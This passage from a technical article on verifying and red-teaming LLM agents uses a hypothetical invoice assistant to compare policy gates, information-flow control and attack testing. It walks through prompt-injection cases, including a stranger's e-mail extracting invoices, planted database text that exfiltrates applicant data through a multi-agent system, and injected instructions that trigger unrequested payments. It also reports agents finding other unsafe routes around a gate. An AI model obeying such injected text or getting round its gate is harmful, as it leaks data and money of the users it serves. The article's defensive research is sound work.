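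The company could add a third invariant, that an invoice goes only to the supplier that issued it. Checking this requires tracking information after the assistant has legitimately obtained it, which policy and network proofs don't do.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described this kind of failure in 1988, using the example of a compiler (a program that translates source code) that he called a "confused deputy." The compiler ran on a shared computer and had permission to write to the files in one directory because it kept usage statistics there. The computer's billing file was in the same directory. When a customer gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the computer checked only the compiler's permission.

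The usual remedy is for the deputy to act with the permissions of whoever made the request. A supplier's e-mail could then make the assistant send only that supplier's invoices, and a stranger's e-mail could not make it send anything. This is hard to arrange with a language model because the model receives the clerk's instructions and the stranger's e-mail as one stretch of text, and no reliable record shows which of them led to a given action.

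In 2025, Willison published a rule of thumb, the "lethal trifecta", for spotting agents that are open to this kind of theft. An agent is in danger if it has access to private data, reads text that strangers can write, and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Anyone can see from the invoice assistant's list of connections that it has all three, without running a solver. But the company can't easily remove one, since the assistant's job is to read suppliers' mail and answer it with details from invoices. The rule also covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out other harm, such as an agent that can't send anything out deleting files because a stranger told it to.

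### What no verifier can decide

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, proves that no program can determine in advance, for every agent, whether it will stay within its permissions. The proof uses the fact that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever (the *halting problem*).

Suppose there were a perfect verifier, which always gave the right answer to "could this agent ever attempt an action outside its permission set?". Take any program *M* and any input *w*. Build an agent with instructions to ignore everything it reads, work through *M* on *w* step by step, and attempt one forbidden action if and only if *M* finishes. Now give this agent to the verifier:

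- If the answer is "unsafe", the agent will at some point attempt the forbidden action, so *M* finishes on *w*.
- If the answer is "safe", the agent never attempts it, so *M* runs forever.

Either way the verifier has solved the halting problem for *M* and *w*, which is impossible in general.

The proof applies only to agents that can carry out any computation. Shi and colleagues cite research showing that agents with external memory and repeated tool use can do this. A real agent has a spending limit and finite storage, so the question is decidable in principle but still infeasible to answer in practice, as with the 1976 theorem about access-control systems.

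The theorem doesn't prove Shi and colleagues' conclusion that static access control can't govern agents. It rules out predicting whether the agent will attempt the forbidden action, but an ordinary permission check would refuse the attempt without predicting it. The theorem also allows for a verifier that sometimes returns "maybe", like Miller's conservative bounds.

In another of their examples, an agent with permission to read e-mail can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. Solving the halting problem wouldn't help here, because the permission set doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

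### Verifying the code around the model

Since nobody can predict what the model will do, an engineer can assume the worst. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* recommends assuming that anything an agent can do for a user, it can also do by mistake or at an attacker's request. The reach set is based on the same assumption. The engineer then has to verify only ordinary software: the tools, the permissions and any code that checks the model's requests before they take effect.

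For example, the company could put a *policy gate* in front of the mail tool, which is ordinary code that allows or blocks each proposed action according to a written policy. The model proposes a recipient and an invoice to attach, and the gate compares the recipient with the address on file for the supplier. To verify the gate, a solver looks for values that satisfy

*Allow*(*recipient*, *invoice*) ∧ *recipient* ≠ *address*(*supplier of invoice*)

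If there are none, the gate will never let the assistant attach an invoice to a message for the wrong person, whatever the model outputs. This applies the same permissiveness test to the company's own code instead of an AWS policy.

The text of the message is harder to control. The model could copy the figures from one supplier's invoice into a reply to another supplier, with nothing attached. The gate's checks on the recipient and the attachment would not reveal where the figures came from.

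### Following labels through the tools

*Data-flow analysis* traces where the information in each value came from. One way is to label data and pass the labels on to any new data that a tool or program makes from it. Microsoft describes labels for confidentiality (who may read the data) and integrity (whether it comes from a trusted source).

Suppose a supplier called Arden asks for a copy of its latest invoice, and another supplier is called Birch. Apart from the company itself, the permitted readers are:

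| Value | Outside readers | Trusted source? |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request to answer today's mail | Anyone | Yes |
| Arden's e-mail | Arden | No |
| Arden's invoice | Arden | No, because Arden wrote it |
| Birch's invoice | Birch | No, because Birch wrote it |
| Reply made from Arden's e-mail and Arden's invoice | Arden | No |
| Reply made from Arden's e-mail and Birch's invoice | Nobody | No |

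When a program combines values *x* and *y*, the result gets the labels

*readers* = *readers*(*x*) ∩ *readers*(*y*)

*trusted* = *trusted*(*x*) ∧ *trusted*(*y*)

where ∩ keeps only the readers that both sets share. The gate then needs one rule, which is to send a message only to someone among its readers. That blocks the stranger, who is on neither supplier's list, and it blocks the reply that mixes Birch's figures into a letter to Arden.

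When the value passes through the model, nobody can trace it, so the model's output has to carry the labels of everything the model has read in the conversation. A workable design therefore has to limit what the model reads. Otherwise, once the assistant has opened an invoice from Arden and one from Birch, it can no longer write to either. If the company also required trusted input for every outgoing message, the assistant could send nothing after reading its first e-mail.

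### Keeping hostile text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain the design in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). A *privileged* model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to carry out the task. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted material but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policies before each tool call.

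For the clerk's request, the privileged model might write a program that fetches today's mail, uses the quarantined model to extract the invoice number from each message, fetches that invoice and sends it to the person who asked. A hostile e-mail can influence which number is extracted, and so which of the planned steps run, but it can't add a step, such as forwarding the whole bucket, because the privileged model never receives the e-mail.

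This separation alone wouldn't stop the stranger, though, because the planned steps already include sending an invoice to whoever asked. Stopping the stranger depends on the policy on readers, which somebody has to have written.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark described earlier, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that the agent completed 77% of tasks in CaMeL's headline configuration, compared with 84% without the protection. Across six model configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points, so whether performance is comparable depends heavily on the model.

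*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design whose planner also tracks labels while the agent runs. The planner can hide selected information from the model so that reading one untrusted document doesn't taint everything that follows. The paper reports "a modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo. FIDES enforces what its designers call *explicit* secrecy, which covers data the agent copies into a message but not what a recipient might infer from whether a message arrives at all. Microsoft has since added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, 2026).

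A group of agents can be vulnerable even when each one is protected separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinator gives tasks to a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinator both handled the planted text as untrusted data, as CaMeL is designed to do. But the coordinator put the summary, including the planted text, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its privileged model read the planted text and added the extra e-mail.

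The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and passes the labels along with the data. On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, so it understates the risk from an attacker who understands the flaw and aims for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any policies, so the figures measure only whether hostile text could change the agents' plans. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer ordinary tasks, though the strongest models lost little.

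### Reading the agent's source code

CaMeL and FIDES attach labels while the agent runs. *Static analysers* instead look for dangerous data flows in the agent's source code before it runs.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) explains why following the data matters, using three small tools that each run a command on the computer. The first includes text from the agent in the command. The second overwrites that text with a fixed value before running the command, so the agent has no influence. The third checks the agent's text against a list of permitted commands. A search for command execution would flag all three equally.

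Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, works backwards from each sensitive operation in a program to determine whether a value from the agent could reach it, and records any check along the way. It analysed 67 public agent projects in 51 minutes and listed 23,866 sensitive operations. It found evidence of a data path from a recognised source to 41% of them, and evidence of a possible check on 13%.

These are leads for an engineer to follow up. Cui separately tested 22 behaviours by reproducing them, and found one confirmed vulnerability, one that was still awaiting disclosure and 20 that existing protections made harmless. This suggests how much checking would be left to do by hand, though 20 in 22 isn't a false-alarm rate because the 22 were not a random sample. The analyser could also miss some paths in TypeScript and JavaScript, where it uses a weaker method that doesn't fully follow types or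 the order of execution.

Agent Audit, an analyser for agents written in Python, covers more of the system. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it combines data-flow analysis with searches for exposed credentials and checks of configuration and privileges. This would suit the invoice assistant, where the danger comes partly from the code and partly from the roles.

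Hou and colleagues built an analyser for a narrower problem, agents that can repeat costly actions without any effective limit. This too is harm within permitted access, since an agent allowed to send e-mail might get stuck in a loop and send the same message all night. Their tool reported 74 problems in 6,549 projects, and manual review confirmed 68. A low false-alarm rate is probably easier to achieve for loops than for leaks, because a missing limit is visible in the code, whereas the danger of a data flow depends on who sends and receives the data. The low rate also doesn't show how many loops the tool missed.

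A data-flow analyser run on the invoice assistant would report that the model chooses the recipient of outgoing mail and that no code checks the choice. The company could have guessed this, so the finding is useful mainly because it shows where to put a gate.

### FAVA: a solver at the gate

Many rules depend on what the agent has already done. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that developers write for coding agents and found that 90% of projects had rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests. A fixed list of permitted tools can't express these rules.

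FAVA first uses a language model to turn the task and its instructions into a structured list of data, actions, destinations and obligations, with the passage that supports each item. Ordinary code then turns the list into a *permission graph*. Each point is a source of data, an action or a destination, and the arrows show what depends on what. For every point *v*, the solver has two kinds of yes-or-no variable:

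- *H*[*v*, *label*] is true if the data at *v* carries the label.
- *A*[*v*, *permission*] is true if the gate grants *v* the permission.

Labels follow the arrows unless a trusted tool removes them. In the invoice example, the rule that protects Birch would be

¬(*H*[*v*, Birch's data] ∧ *A*[*v*, send to anyone but Birch])

for every *v*. Suppose the assistant reads Birch's invoice, drafts a reply and asks to send it to Arden. The label travels from the invoice to the draft to the message, so *H* is true there. Sending requires *A* to be true as well. The constraints contradict each other, and the gate refuses and shows the path that the data took. A rule about order works similarly: permission to commit implies that an earlier point records passing tests. The gate adds each new event to the graph and solves again before the next action, which usually takes less than a millisecond.

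Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases and report that it made the right decision in 90.5%, blocking 98.9% of the actions it should have blocked. The results look different next to those of a gate that refuses everything:

| Test set | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions allowed | FAVA correct | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
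| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| All | 631 of 638 | 94 of 163 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

On the two sets where FAVA had to work from loosely worded tasks, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless actions and did no better overall than refusing everything. The benchmark supplied evidence that marked the violations in the recorded traces, which makes FAVA's perfect score on them less impressive. The 35 public cases are the best sign that the method can separate good actions from bad.

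Most errors arose outside the solver. In one case, the task was to write an apology that quoted an offensive remark. The language model labelled the quotation as new offensive content, so the gate blocked the message. In another, the model missed a project's rules about testing, so the graph contained no obligation for the solver to enforce. FAVA also blocks anything the language model marks as sensitive or ambiguous, even when the solver finds no violation. Zhang and colleagues state that their formal guarantee applies only once the evidence is in the graph.

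### Agenra: a verified core and an incomplete policy

In *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), the application's developers write the policy in a formal language, which avoids the translation step. The part of the gate that decides on each call is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. The surrounding Python code, which translates the policy and runs the tools, has no such proof. The Z3 solver is used only in some of the offline analysis.

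Their main example closely resembles the invoice assistant. An agent must send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The policy allows at most one attempt and requires the text to be public and to come from the tool that removes the private fields. It also requires the address to come from one designated directory lookup, so an e-mail that suggests a different address for Alice has no effect.

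Limits on how many times a permission can be used make policies surprisingly easy to break, because even a change that only adds access can block a legitimate task. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the gate searches those permissions in that order. The agent can delete A and then B. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The agent could also delete A twice, which the original policy forbade.

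Agenra can prove that a change keeps every previously permitted sequence of calls working. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 test changes, and Agenra certified all 21 that did so and none of the other 30. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two breaks no existing task, but it allows a second message. A separate analysis looks for forbidden sequences by searching every possible run up to a chosen length. The number of states to visit grows quickly with that length, and in the report example it rose from about 67,000 for six events to 12.3 million for eight.

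In trials with live models, attacks got an agent running on the Qwen model to send the private report in 15 of 20 runs without a gate and in none with Agenra. A guard the team wrote by hand also stopped all of them. Attacks still disrupted the work. With or without protection, Qwen completed the task in only 5 of 20 attacked runs, compared with every run without an attack.

The hand-written guard did better in one respect. When the team replayed the calls that the agents had proposed, Agenra's gate admitted five messages to Alice whose text hadn't come from the tool that removes private fields, and the hand-written guard admitted none. The verified core had enforced its policy correctly, but the policy in those trials didn't yet require the text to come from that tool. After the team added this rule, the gate refused all five.

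### NOMOS: rules translated from prose

Most companies write their policies in ordinary prose, and few employ people who can write them in a formal language. NOMOS uses a language model to translate the prose into rules for a gate. The model must choose each rule's condition, such as "the user has not confirmed", from a fixed list and name the tools the rule applies to. NOMOS then runs simple checks against the tools' published descriptions to find rules that can't work. It doesn't use a solver or theorem prover.

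The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules (37%) for an airline's customer-service policy and 7 of 53 (13%) for a retailer's. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started. The check removed those two tools from the rule. After Yu and colleagues merged duplicates and dropped rules that appeared in only a few of the model's attempts, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

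The effect on the agent's behaviour was large. Yu and colleagues used a separate, hand-written set of rules to count violations among the agent's changes to bookings and orders:

| | Violations without the gate | With the gate | Tasks completed without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline's starting figure falls from 66.3% to 36.8% under a looser reading of the policy, in which one "yes" from the customer can cover several changes. The gated airline agent also made only a third as many changes, which explains part of the drop in the number of violations but not the drop in the rate.

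A bad rule can pass every structural check. For a telephone company, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on sending payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they should be sent. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Other errors remained, such as a rule from the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the airline's policy allows. In retail, more than half the remaining violations fell under two clauses that never became rules.

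*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the whole field. On one benchmark, 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. NOMOS's task is easier because its model chooses from a short list of conditions, but those conditions can't express every clause.

Dantas and colleagues also describe a study in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because it found other unsafe ways to proceed. The NOMOS results were more encouraging, at least for the airline, where the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. With one or two studies on each side, it is too early to say which result is typical. Dantas and colleagues give most of their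 survey's main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

### Permitted but mistaken

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS against prompt injection, on all four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. They wrote a one-page policy for each, since the benchmark has none. Most of these policies' protection comes from checking whether the user named the person, channel or address that an action affects.

| Workplace | Attack success without the gate | With the gate | Ordinary tasks completed without the gate | With the gate |
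|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack (team messaging) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The rule blocks little legitimate work where users name the target themselves, as they usually do for payments. It severely limits the agent in team messaging, where a typical request is to read what a colleague posted and act on it. This is because it refuses any link that reaches the agent through something it read, whether a colleague posted it or an attacker planted it.

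In banking, a transfer may also go to anyone in the account's transaction history. The gate blocked payment of a genuine bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. It also allowed payments the user hadn't asked for. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent responded to an injected instruction by sending money to somebody the user had paid before. AgentDojo didn't count these as successful attacks because the money hadn't gone where the attacker wanted. With a different model, the agent made such payments in 11 of 140 attacks, moving $41,250.

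A stricter rule could require a specific request for each payment. Yu and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. It would still depend on the records the gate checks. If the invoice company gave its assistant a payment tool, and a regular supplier billed £9,100 for a £1,900 order, the payee would be known, the account number would be correct, and the clerk would have asked the assistant to pay that invoice. A gate could catch the overcharge by comparing the bill with the purchase order. If the bill matched the order but the goods never arrived, the gate could catch the problem only if somebody had recorded the deliveries.

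The company could also require a person to approve each payment. Agenra supports this with an approval that is valid for one exact call, so the agent can't change the recipient afterwards or reuse the approval. The gate checks that the approval exists and matches the call, but it can't check whether the reviewer was right to give it.

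## How can the two methods be combined?

A computed reach set depends on assumptions about services and settings, which attack tests can check. A company can therefore compute first, then spend its testing time on whatever the computation had to assume:

1. Write the invariants.
2. Compute the reach set, with the model free to output anything.
3. Remove access that the agent doesn't need.
4. Compute again, assuming in turn that an attacker controls each service the agent can reach.
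5. Attack the assumptions that remain, and try to misuse the access the agent keeps.
6. Add each finding to the analysis as a new fact or rule.
7. Repeat when something changes.

### From invariants to a smaller reach set

Take the invoice assistant as it was at the start, with a code service that can read every bucket and a package server connected to the internet. Its first invariants named forbidden things, such as payroll, and so left out the employees' medical claims that nobody had thought of. It is safer to list what the assistant may do and forbid everything else:

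- It reads only its own mail and the invoice bucket.
- It connects only to the package server and to the company's mail, storage and code services.
- It reveals an invoice only to the supplier that issued it.

The computation needs two rules, where ← means "if":

reach(*x*) ← the assistant has access to *x*

reach(*x*) ← reach(*s*) ∧ service *s* gives its users access to *x*

A program applies the rules repeatedly until they yield no new access. The code service runs anything its users submit, so it gives them access to everything its role can read. If the package server fetches missing packages from one public registry, it gives its users access to that registry. The rules don't mention the model, because they assume it will make any possible request.

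In the first result, all three invariants fail, so the company restricts what the assistant can reach. It sets up a second copy of the code service for the assistant, with a role that can read only invoices, and removes the assistant's access to the analysts' copy. It turns off fetching on the package server. It also puts a policy gate in front of the mail tool, so the assistant can write only to suppliers on file and attach only the recipient's own invoices.

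| | Reach set at first | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Every bucket in the account | The invoice bucket |
| Network | The package server and, through it, the registry | The package server |
| E-mail | Any file, to anyone | A supplier's own invoices as attachments; any text, to any supplier on file |

One violation remains because the gate can't keep another supplier's figures out of a message's text. The company leaves this to its testers for now.

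### What if an attacker controls a service?

So far, every service has behaved as intended. Another rule drops that assumption:

service *s* gives its users access to *x* ← an attacker controls *s* ∧ *s* has access to *x*

For each service, the engineer adds the fact that an attacker controls it, recomputes the reach set, and then removes the fact.

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a tool that did this for ordinary company networks. It is written in Datalog, the language of facts and if-then rules that one version of Tiros also uses. Scanners supply facts about the programs on each machine and their known flaws, and a firewall tool supplies facts about which machines can connect. MulVAL's 24 rules describe how attacks proceed. For example, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a suitable flaw and the attacker can connect to it. From that machine,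 the attacker can then connect to any other machine the network allows. The administrators list who may access which data, and MulVAL reports any other access that is possible under the rules.

Ou and his co-authors tried it on a network with 700 users, where the scanner found four known flaws on the workstations. Only one led to a violation, because the other three were useful only to someone who already had an account. The administrators repaired only that one, so they didn't have to restart the machines to fix the rest.

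MulVAL can prepare for flaws that nobody has reported yet by adding an imaginary flaw to each program, or to each pair of programs. On a simulated network with 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, checking the kinds one at a time took 12 seconds on a 2005 computer, and checking all 190 pairs took 273 seconds. MulVAL is fast partly because it assumes that attackers never lose access by gaining more, so it can accumulate facts without considering the order in which an attacker acts.

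Under one of MulVAL's rules, an attacker who can change a program file gains the access of whoever runs the program. In an example from Ou and colleagues, the attacker takes over a web server and then a file server, alters programs stored there, and waits for somebody at a workstation to run one. A similar attack could work through the package server if the analysts' code service and the assistant's both install packages from it. An attacker could alter a package, wait for the analysts' service to install it, and use it to read payroll under that service's role.

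| Service the attacker controls | Added to the reach set | After another repair |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's code service | Nothing | Nothing |
| Package server | Any outside machine, on port 443; every bucket, through the analysts' code service | Nothing |
| Mail service | Any mailbox it stores; any outside machine it can connect to | The same |
| Mail gate | Any invoice, to anyone | The same |

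The fix is to give the assistant its own package server, which has no route to the internet and can answer connections but not open them. An employee copies in the few packages the assistant needs. The separate code service is also useful here, because if the analysts and the assistant had shared one copy under two roles, an attacker who controlled it would have had both.

The company can't remove the mail service or the gate, since the assistant's job is to answer mail. Its setup would therefore not meet OpenAI's new requirement that no single compromised service should open a way to the internet. The second and third invariants depend on the mail service and the gate working correctly.

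### When red teams checked MulVAL's predictions

A conclusion that something is unreachable is only as reliable as the facts and rules used to compute it. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, ran both methods on the same ordinary networks, which had no AI agents. The tool, MulVAL, predicted which of 199 virtual machines in eight fictitious organisations an outsider could take over completely. Two Swedish teams of security specialists then attacked the machines for 48 hours, using only publicly available tools.

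| MulVAL's prediction | Teams took over | Teams did not |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The teams took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL had ruled out, but only 8% of the rest. MulVAL was certainly wrong about the 34 machines in the second row, which the teams took over even though it had ruled them out. It may not have been wrong about the 74 in the first row, because two days of failed attacks don't prove that a machine is safe.

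In all 34 cases, the attackers used a flaw that the vulnerability scanner had missed, so it was absent from MulVAL's input. Adding the missing flaws corrected only 7 predictions. In the other 27, MulVAL also wrongly assumed that a flaw exploitable over the network gives an attacker an ordinary user's access, when these flaws gave full control. With both problems corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers.

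The error rate may not apply to other networks, because some of these machines had gone a decade without updates and the simulated users opened every attachment they received. But the test shows how to use attack results to correct an analysis, since each attack wrongly judged impossible revealed a missing fact, a wrong rule or both.

Assuming flaws in every program would avoid the dependence on a scanner, but it would also produce more false alarms. When Sommestad and Sandström counted any level of access as a takeover, MulVAL could predict all 40 takeovers without the corrected rule, but it also flagged the vast majority of the machines that the teams had failed to take over.

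### Choosing what to attack

Testers can attack the assumptions about the invoice assistant's services without using the model. The analysis assumes the model can output anything, so a tester can take its place, submitting programs to the code service and proposing messages to the gate. This is quicker than trying to influence a model by e-mail, and the results still apply if the company changes the model.

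| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The analysis includes every way out of the code machine | Run programs that try each kind of connection, including address lookups and IPv6 |
| The package server opens no connections | Request packages that it doesn't have, and watch its traffic |
| The gate matches every invoice to the right supplier | Propose thousands of random pairs of invoices and recipients |
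| The mail service sends only what the gate has approved | Try to reach the mail service without going through the gate |

Testing for misuse of permitted access requires the real model, because the testers need to learn whether a hostile e-mail can make the assistant quote one supplier's figures to another. If all *n* attempts fail, the 3/*n* bound applies only to attacks like the ones they tried and to the version of the model they tested.

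A failed attack may also reflect a weak attacker. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson spent 1,700 hours testing four automated attack tools in a simulated network. One tool, Lore, gained control of 97% of the machines on average. Caldera gained control of 7% and Infection Monkey of none, so a company that had used only Infection Monkey might have thought the network was secure.

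The invoice company can check its testers by keeping a copy of the original configuration, which is known to contain a path to payroll, and filling it with dummy files. If the testers can't get a payroll file out of that copy, their failure to get one out of the repaired system is weak evidence that no path remains.

### Recording findings and repeating the analysis

Suppose a tester's program finds that the code machine can use the company's address-lookup server, which forwards lookups to outside servers. AWS's code interpreter and OpenAI's sandbox both had gaps of this kind. It is better for the engineer to first add the missing connection as a fact, along with a rule that the lookup server can pass data to outside machines, than to just block lookups from that one machine. The next computation then reports the violation for every agent that can use the server. The company restricts the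 server to internal names, and the assistant's network reach shrinks back to the package server.

Suppose the testers also get the assistant to quote one supplier's prices to another in 3 of 200 attempts. This path was already in the computed reach set, but the result shows that the problem is urgent. The company replaces free text with a standard reply, which ordinary code fills in from the recipient's own invoices, and sends other questions to a clerk. Whatever the model outputs, the assistant can now send suppliers only their own details, and all three invariants hold as long as the mail service and the gate work.

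Both kinds of result go out of date, but for different reasons:

| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A policy, role, route or firewall rule | The computation |
| The agent gets a new tool or service | The computation, including the assumed compromises, and tests of the new service |
| The gate or a service gets a software update | Tests of the assumptions about it |
| The model | Tests with hostile e-mail |

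A computation usually takes seconds or minutes, so the company can run one on each proposed change before it takes effect. Changes that somebody makes directly in the live system skip this check, so they need an alert and a new computation.

### What AWS recommends

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* similarly recommends alerting the security team as soon as anybody changes an agent's policies, role or permissions boundary (the cap on what a role may do). It also recommends running Access Analyzer across the organisation, acting on its findings every week, and having people review the riskiest agents most often. People can judge what the tool can't, such as whether upcoming work will need a permission that nobody uses now.

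This review covers removing access and repeating the check, but much of the evidence for removing access comes from logs of what each role has used. In the original configuration, the assistant regularly submitted programs and the analysts regularly read many buckets, so neither permission would have looked unused and the path to payroll could have survived the review. A permissions boundary on the assistant's role wouldn't have closed that path either, because the code service reads the file under its own role. The review also has no step in which anyone assumes a service is compromised or attacks the running agent.

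### Cedar: checking the model against the code

Testers can also look directly for differences between a formal model and the real system. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team behind Cedar, AWS's language for authorization policies, does this every day.

A Cedar policy permits or forbids actions. One component decides each request, and another, the validator, checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them. Cedar's developers wrote both components twice, as a short, readable model in the proof language Lean and as fast production code in Rust. They then proved properties of the model, for example that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy.

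To compare the two versions, a program generates millions of random policies and requests, runs both versions on them and reports any disagreement in the results. The team also tests some properties of the production code directly. For example, printing a policy and reading it back should give the same policy. Each test runs for six hours a day.

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proving properties of the model | 4 |
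| Comparing the model with the production code | 10 |
| Testing properties of the production code | 11 |

The two methods covered different things, so the totals don't show which is better. For example, the code that reads in policies has no Lean model, so no proof could have found its bugs. One of the four bugs found by proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs, which the random tests were extremely unlikely to generate. The comparison also exposed mistakes in the model itself, which had rejected a valid way of writing an IPv6 address.

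Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the random tests missed. One was in the production code for `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group, so it could have affected who got access. Random tests can also be wasted on trivial cases. In policies from one of the team's generators, more than a third of the conditions were just "true" or "false", and the team had to write another generator to get more useful ones.

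These generators take a lot of work to write and maintain. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* that the Cedar team took about six months to write a working draft of its policy generator, and has had to change it in 39 of the 41 months since its release. Ng and colleagues instead derived a generator automatically from a formal description of valid policies, which an AI model helped to write. They also proved how often the generator produces certain interesting cases. Proofs and random tests can therefore improve each other.

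The invoice company could run a much simpler comparison. A program would pick roles and files at random, compute whether each role can read each file, and then try the real request in a test account. Any disagreement would mean the analysis had a fact or rule wrong.

### Cedar as a gate for agents

Cedar now also controls agents' tool calls in an AWS service that became generally available in March, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks any call that no policy permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor, the same assumption that defines a reach set.

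Administrators can describe their rules in ordinary language, and a language model translates them into Cedar. Automated checks then look for mistakes such as a reference to a tool that doesn't exist, a condition that nothing can satisfy or a policy that permits everything. When somebody attaches policies to a gateway, the service checks all of them together for conflicts.

A separate open-source tool compares old and new versions of the policies. In AWS's example, a shop gives a discount on large orders, except for limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The tool reports that the new policy permits more than the old one, even though the longer condition looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

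None of these checks can establish whether a consistent policy is the one the company needs. The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. The invoice assistant's e-mail could go through the gateway, but a program in the code service opens its own connection to the package server. The company would still have to analyse its roles and network.

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't express a rule such as "no more than 20 e-mails an hour". AWS has added a second language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on what happened earlier. A Dogwood rule can, for instance, allow an agent to sell shares only if somebody approved the sale within the past hour. But InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's formal analysis no longer works on a set of policies that includes such rules. These rules are therefore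 a good target for red-teaming.

AWS gives an example of how a transfer limit can fail. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total, and it requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

Testers should also try starting new sessions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller supplies the session identifier, and each new session starts counting from zero. A limit on the invoice assistant's e-mails would hold only if a hostile model could not make the surrounding software start another session.

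### Working with part of the configuration

The computation described so far needs every relevant policy, but a bank or hospital may not want to show all its policies to an outside reviewer. *Efficient IAM Greybox Penetration Testing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called TAC that works from the customer's answers to yes-or-no questions instead. The customer limits the number of questions and can refuse to answer any of them. Two questions would be enough to find the invoice assistant's original path to payroll: whether the assistant may submit programs to the code service, and whether the service's role may read payroll.

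TAC starts with a graph in which nearly every permission is unknown. After each "yes", it works out what further access follows, and it stops if the attacker's starting role gains the forbidden permission. A neural network chooses the questions. Hu and colleagues trained it on 2,000 artificial cases, with a penalty for every question it asked. They then compared TAC with three scanners that could see the whole configuration:

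| Test cases | Questions allowed | Missed by TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 artificial | 10 | 57% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 500 artificial | 100 | 27% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 31 from Bishop Fox | 10 | 26% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 31 from Bishop Fox | 20 | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 2 from real companies | 60 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

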